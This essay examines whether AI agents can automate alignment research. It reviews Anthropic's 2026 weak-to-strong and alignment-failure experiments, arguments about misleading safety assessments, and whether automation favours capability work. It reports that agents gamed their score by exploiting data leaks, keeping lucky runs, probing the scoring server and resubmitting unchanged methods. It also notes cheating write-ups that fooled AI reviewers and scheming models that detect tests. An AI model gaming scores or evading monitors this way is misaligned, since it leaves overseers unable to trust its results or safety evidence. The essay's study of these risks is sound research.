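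Dai also discusses an objection he attributes to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the use of human ratings to train language models. The objection is that solving a legible problem can be a step towards solving a less legible one, as when researchers learn to align today's models before trying to align far more capable ones. In the table, work on the visible problem would then also raise the yearly chance of solving the hidden one. Dai would ask how strong that connection is, and whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer to work on.

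The importance of the hidden problems is hard to judge because examples are hard to give. Dai left them out of his original argument because he expected most readers to misunderstand or dismiss an illegible problem. He soon published a list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, which includes the danger that AI systems will be bad at philosophy and make disastrous mistakes after people come to rely on them. A sceptic could reply that some problems are obscure because they are unimportant. Obscurity alone doesn't show whether a problem matters, so each one needs its own argument.

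This dispute bears on Marks's proposal because metrics make problems legible. He hopes that good results on testbeds will persuade AI companies to use the winning tools before releasing new models. But a company leader who hears that auditors now find 95% of planted flaws may be more willing to approve a release, even if no testbed contains the flaws that matter most.

But a metric that visibly fails can make a hidden problem easier to see. Researchers had worried for years that models would behave differently under test, and the gap between 0% and 8% made that worry easy to explain to an executive in a minute. Auditors could deliberately draw attention to hidden problems by listing, next to every success rate, the kinds of flaw that nobody has built a testbed for.

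## AI systems doing alignment research for a score

People who adopt a research metric usually have time to notice when it goes wrong, because they can try only a few methods a month, while AI agents can try hundreds in a week. In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which its model Claude did alignment research largely on its own, with the goal of raising a score. Both used "outcome-gradable" problems, meaning a program can score the results.

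### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first experiment, published in April, was about weak-to-strong supervision, or training a strong AI model using only the judgments of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI more capable than they are.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models. In the main task, a model reads two chatbot answers and decides which is better. They scored each training method by its "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

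PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy after training on correct answers − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct answers. A method that gets the student to 70% using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct answers.

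Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. In the example, 0.23 corresponds to 64.6% accuracy and 0.97 to 79.4%.

Each agent had its own workspace, which did not contain the correct answers. The agents sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR score, and shared findings and code with each other. Nobody told them how to organise their work. In earlier trials, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse, because they rushed into full experiments without first running small ones to check whether an idea was sound.

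Most of the methods are easy to understand. One, which had a PGR of 0.78, estimated how likely each of the teacher's labels was to be wrong, partly from the student's initial predictions, and trained the student on the corrected labels. Wen and colleagues found other ideas stranger, but understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than inventing them would have.

The 0.97 probably overstates the agents' success. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers therefore tried two of the best methods on new subjects, changing only their settings. The top method scored 0.94 at judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 at judging code, still double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code, because it relied on the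 student's own first guesses, which were much poorer there.

The maths result is good evidence that the agents had found something more general than a trick for one dataset. But a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, produced a gain of only half a point, which could easily have been noise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78. The best method therefore remains untested at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect the gain was small because they asked the model for its opinion too crudely. The method may also have depended on quirks of the two small models, as Anthropic says the agents' methods tend to.

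### Converging on one idea and gaming the score

In the main run, the researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of training examples. A second team of nine agents received no starting points. These agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the student on its own answers, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human baseline.

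Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into eleven families and measured their variety by entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p₁₁ log₂ p₁₁)

Here each p is the share of agents working on one family, and families with no agents count as zero. Entropy is 3 bits when eight agents work on eight different families and 0 when all eight work on the same one. It collapsed quickly in the team without starting points and held up in the other. With only one team of each kind, luck may explain part of the difference in their results.

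Zollman's simulated scientists had a similar problem, because groups that shared every result could abandon a good method too early. But sharing also helps. When researchers removed the agents' shared forum in the later experiment, the best score appeared to fall from 23% to 17%, though this comparison also used single runs.

Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying. This can work only if the score reliably separates good ideas from bad ones.

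The agents also gamed the score. They exploited patterns in the data that revealed answers without the teacher's help, kept the results of lucky runs, and used the scoring server's feedback to learn about the correct answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating.

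Some of the tricks would have passed an ordinary check for overfitting. In maths and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on harder questions, because those questions contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

### Ten alignment failures

In the second experiment, published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten separate problems, including deception, flattery, harmful answers to disguised requests, and reward hacking. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix small open models. Each run worked as follows:

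1. Four agents surveyed earlier research on the failure.
2. Five others each proposed a training method and wrote a description of it before seeing any result.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected prohibited shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.
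5. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these figures. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, its ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent had to improve the model's score on every benchmark. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise only one, the result did not carry over to other tests, which supports the earlier advice to use several metrics.

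The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For every failure, the top-scoring method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Nearly all the results held on models up to 4.7 times larger and in tests with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour.

This is stronger evidence than the April score because agents received no feedback from the withheld tests. But the auditor looked for the same kinds of behaviour that the benchmarks measured. The tests show that a fix for deception works in new situations, but not that the benchmarks capture every kind of deception that matters.

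The fixes may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Anthropic reported that Claude's methods did not degrade the models' general capabilities, but an appendix to the full report shows that scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The methods still passed the capability check because each fall was within the check's margin of error. But if every change were independent and equally likely to be up or down, all ten would fall only once in 1,024 times. Some of the runs used the same original model, so they weren't fully independent, but chance is unlikely to explain all the falls. The paper version of the study says the methods "largely" preserved capability, which is more accurate.

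### Working on a stronger Claude

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit. The version Anthropic released closed 72%.

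A company could plausibly use a model to help align its successor, so this result matters more than fixing small models. But here Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but that procedure has to deal with much more than ten failures. The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), cautions that the finding does not directly apply to overall alignment.

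A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 checked the records of 1,601 attempts in the main experiment and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score through random variation. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the study reported. The monitor may have missed some cheating, partly because it was the same model as the agents and may have shared some of their weaknesses. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model's written reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts, but acknowledges that this may not hold for future models.

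Anthropic also asks whether the experiment measured the right things. Some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. The tests checked only a few capabilities, so a method could have damaged others. Petri is a proxy for misbehaviour in real use. Nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### Why the comparison with people is limited

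The human baseline in April came from two people tuning existing methods. At eight hours a day, they would have worked about 112 hours in total, while the agents worked 800 and were free to invent new methods. The agents improved greatly on a reasonable starting point, but the result doesn't show how well people would have done with the same freedom and number of attempts.

The August study recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, each of whom had published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write down an idea, which the study then implemented. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas.

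But the researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. An agent whose idea failed in the same way could try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it, as with private testing on Chatbot Arena.

Anthropic's chart for deception makes the difference look especially large. It shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, but the 20% is the average of six human proposals, while the 85% is the average of the best results from several runs. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method performed only 20% better than the best human proposal. The two best methods for deception used the same central idea, training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure.

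A fairer test would let people see their scores and revise their methods, or compare their ideas with each agent's first attempt. Chen and colleagues accept that their test isn't a direct comparison. They see the results as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing or building the benchmarks, agents finding promising methods, and people refining those methods. Cost favours this division, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers were paid $150.

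Starting agents from a researcher's idea did not help either. Thirty runs that began with a human idea did about as well as 30 that didn't, and giving five agents different human ideas made no difference. But distinct starting points had helped a lot in April. The later agents were more capable and had a shared survey of the literature, and the problems already had well-known remedies. Of the methods they proposed for flattery, 98% used one published technique.

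People may matter more when there is no benchmark yet. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people were still pivotal, particularly in coming up with ideas. The two findings are compatible because raising a score is a different task from deciding what to score.

### Convincing but wrong safety assessments

Chen and colleagues consider their experiment comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance decide whether a fix works. Much alignment research has no such benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automating it could lead developers to release a dangerous AI even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming, meaning that they are not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Their argument runs as follows:

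1. Before releasing a new AI, developers need an estimate of the probability that it is scheming. The estimate must be accurate as well as low.
2. They have only indirect tests of how the AI would use the power to do serious harm. Someone has to judge what these tests imply, and then combine many results.
3. People make systematic mistakes in both tasks. Agents that learn from human approval will therefore make errors that people tend to miss.
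4. These errors will be harder to find in AI research than in human research.
5. Developers may discover such an error only when it causes a catastrophe.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers could feel confident in a thorough, well-reviewed safety assessment that is badly wrong.

A numerical example shows the problem of combining results. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. A harmless model passes every safety test, and a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each test. If the results are independent, ten passes reduce the probability that the model is scheming to about 1 in 4,000.

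Now suppose all the tests work only if the model can't tell when someone is testing it, and there is a 10% chance that a scheming model can tell. A scheming model that can tell would pass every test.

| Tests passed | Probability of scheming if results are independent | Probability with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 2.4% |

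After ten tests, a developer who treats the results as independent underestimates the risk by a factor of about 100. Another 90 tests barely reduce the real risk, but they lower the mistaken estimate even further. Agents can produce those tests quickly, but their time would be better spent testing the assumption the tests share, as Anthropic did when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

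The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to accept it. Training favours work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that tells the model what the test is for. Copies of the same model tend to make the same errors, and they produce more research than people can read carefully. Eventually their arguments may be too difficult for anyone to follow.

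A Redwood Research post on misaligned behaviour in current models reports that AI systems are getting better at making their work look good faster than they are getting better at doing it, especially when the work is hard to check. Runs that cheated sometimes accomplished less but looked better to an AI reviewer, and some write-ups fooled reviewers told to look for that exact kind of cheating. The evidence is mainly the author's own experience of using two Claude models on very difficult tasks. The author thought it about 70% likely that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on similar tasks, but expected it to persist on work that experts often disagree about.

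Automated research can also be easier to check in some ways. Agents can record every failed experiment, which people rarely do. In the August study, agents had to describe each method before seeing its result, so they could not invent a justification afterwards. Developers could also have another company's model review the work, which would remove some of the shared errors, though models trained on similar data would still share many.

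The argument gives a reason an assessment could go wrong but no estimate of how often this would happen. People also combine evidence badly, so developers need to know whether automated research would produce worse assessments than people would in the time available. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that would help, in which an agent hides errors in a collection of research papers and reviewers with AI assistance try to find them.

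### Using checkable work to improve the rest

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks developers can automate alignment research in stages. They could start with experiments, which researchers are fairly good at judging. They could then use a huge number of automated experiments to find better ways of judging the conceptual work that experiments cannot settle.

Some of these experiments would test "scalable oversight", which means helping people judge work that they could not judge unaided. Researchers could take a question with a known answer, have one AI argue for it and another for a wrong answer, and see whether a non-expert can pick the right one. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. In philosophy, where there are few agreed answers, they could insert subtle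 mistakes into arguments and see which methods help people find them.

Other experiments would study how behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. Researchers can train a model on tasks that are easy to check, then test it on harder ones they can still check. If they learn to predict when good behaviour carries over, they will have some basis for predicting how a model will behave on work they can't check.

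Anthropic's April experiment is a small example of this approach. Weak-to-strong supervision is hard in the same way as judging research beyond the judge's ability. Anthropic hopes that a sufficiently general method would let it train agents to do work that is harder to check. The uneven results on code and the failed trial on Sonnet 4 suggest that the agents have not yet found such a method.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing oversight methods would be enough. These methods usually try to break a hard judgment into easier ones, but some of the parts may still be hard, such as judging how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a large one. The methods also lack a good way to combine answers that share assumptions, so a reviewer could check each of the ten tests in the example correctly and still reach the wrong total.

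The two sides disagree less than it first appears. Carlsmith accepts that assembling a safety assessment is partly conceptual work, and Bowkis and colleagues also propose experiments with known answers, such as testing how well agents combine predictions about related events. They disagree about how well success on these problems would transfer to judging whether a very capable AI is safe, where nobody can look up the answer. Carlsmith's plan is worth trying because even partial improvements in judgment would help, but a good record on problems with known answers would not be enough to justify releasing such an AI.

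*Alignment is not solved*, a post about progress at Anthropic, argues that if people can work out how to align a superintelligence, an automated researcher of human ability can too. This is a reasonable claim about ability, but people would still have to recognise which of the automated researcher's answers was right.

### Does automation favour capability research?

Even if agents do good alignment research, they may speed up capability research more. The argument is that agents improve fastest on work a program can score, and that capability research contains more of this work. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds that much of the vaguer work in capability research eventually gets a score too. An idea for improving capabilities is hard to grade on its own, but a good one should lead to better benchmark results. An idea for controlling a superintelligence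 has no equally safe final test.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If agents can do a share s of the work k times faster, and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Suppose agents can do 80% of capability research and 40% of alignment research, both ten times faster. Capability research then speeds up 3.6 times and alignment research only 1.6 times. Making the agents even faster hardly helps alignment, because people still have to do the other 60%. Carlsmith's plan would raise the agents' share of alignment research, which would speed up 2.2 times if that share reached 60%. These shares are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Even equal speed-ups might not be enough, because researchers need to know how to align a system by the time someone builds it.

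Carlsmith gives some reasons to expect a smaller difference between how easily alignment research and capability research can be automated. Reward hacking and flattery also hinder capability research, so companies have a commercial reason to fix them. Many alignment experiments need less computing power. But when a commenter argued that capability researchers have objective measures such as revenue, Carlsmith agreed that capability research may well be inherently easier to automate.

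The two Anthropic experiments show that at least some alignment problems can have useful scores, which agents can improve quickly and cheaply. These results count against any claim that automation will help only capability research. They can't show which kind of research automation helps more, because neither experiment gave the same agents a comparable capability problem. The researchers also chose problems that were easy to score, and Anthropic calls weak-to-strong supervision "unusually well-suited to automation".

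The April result may also count as capabilities research. A method that gets accurate judgments from a strong model despite poor training labels would also help a company that only wanted a better model. If agents discover many methods like this, they could speed up both kinds of research at once.

Chen and colleagues worry that alignment's advantage in fast experiments may not last. Their agents could try about 150 methods in a 48-hour run because each method needed only half an hour of training and a quick test. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days. If each test took two days, five agents each running one test at a time could try only five methods in a run. Capability researchers also have slow experiments, such as very large training runs, but they can usually see from the score whether one worked.

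Researchers could test the asymmetry by giving the same agents the same budget for pairs of problems, such as making a small model better at maths and making it less deceptive. They could then compare how much of each improvement survives on tests the agents never saw. This test would leave out the alignment problems that nobody knows how to score, where the difference may be largest.
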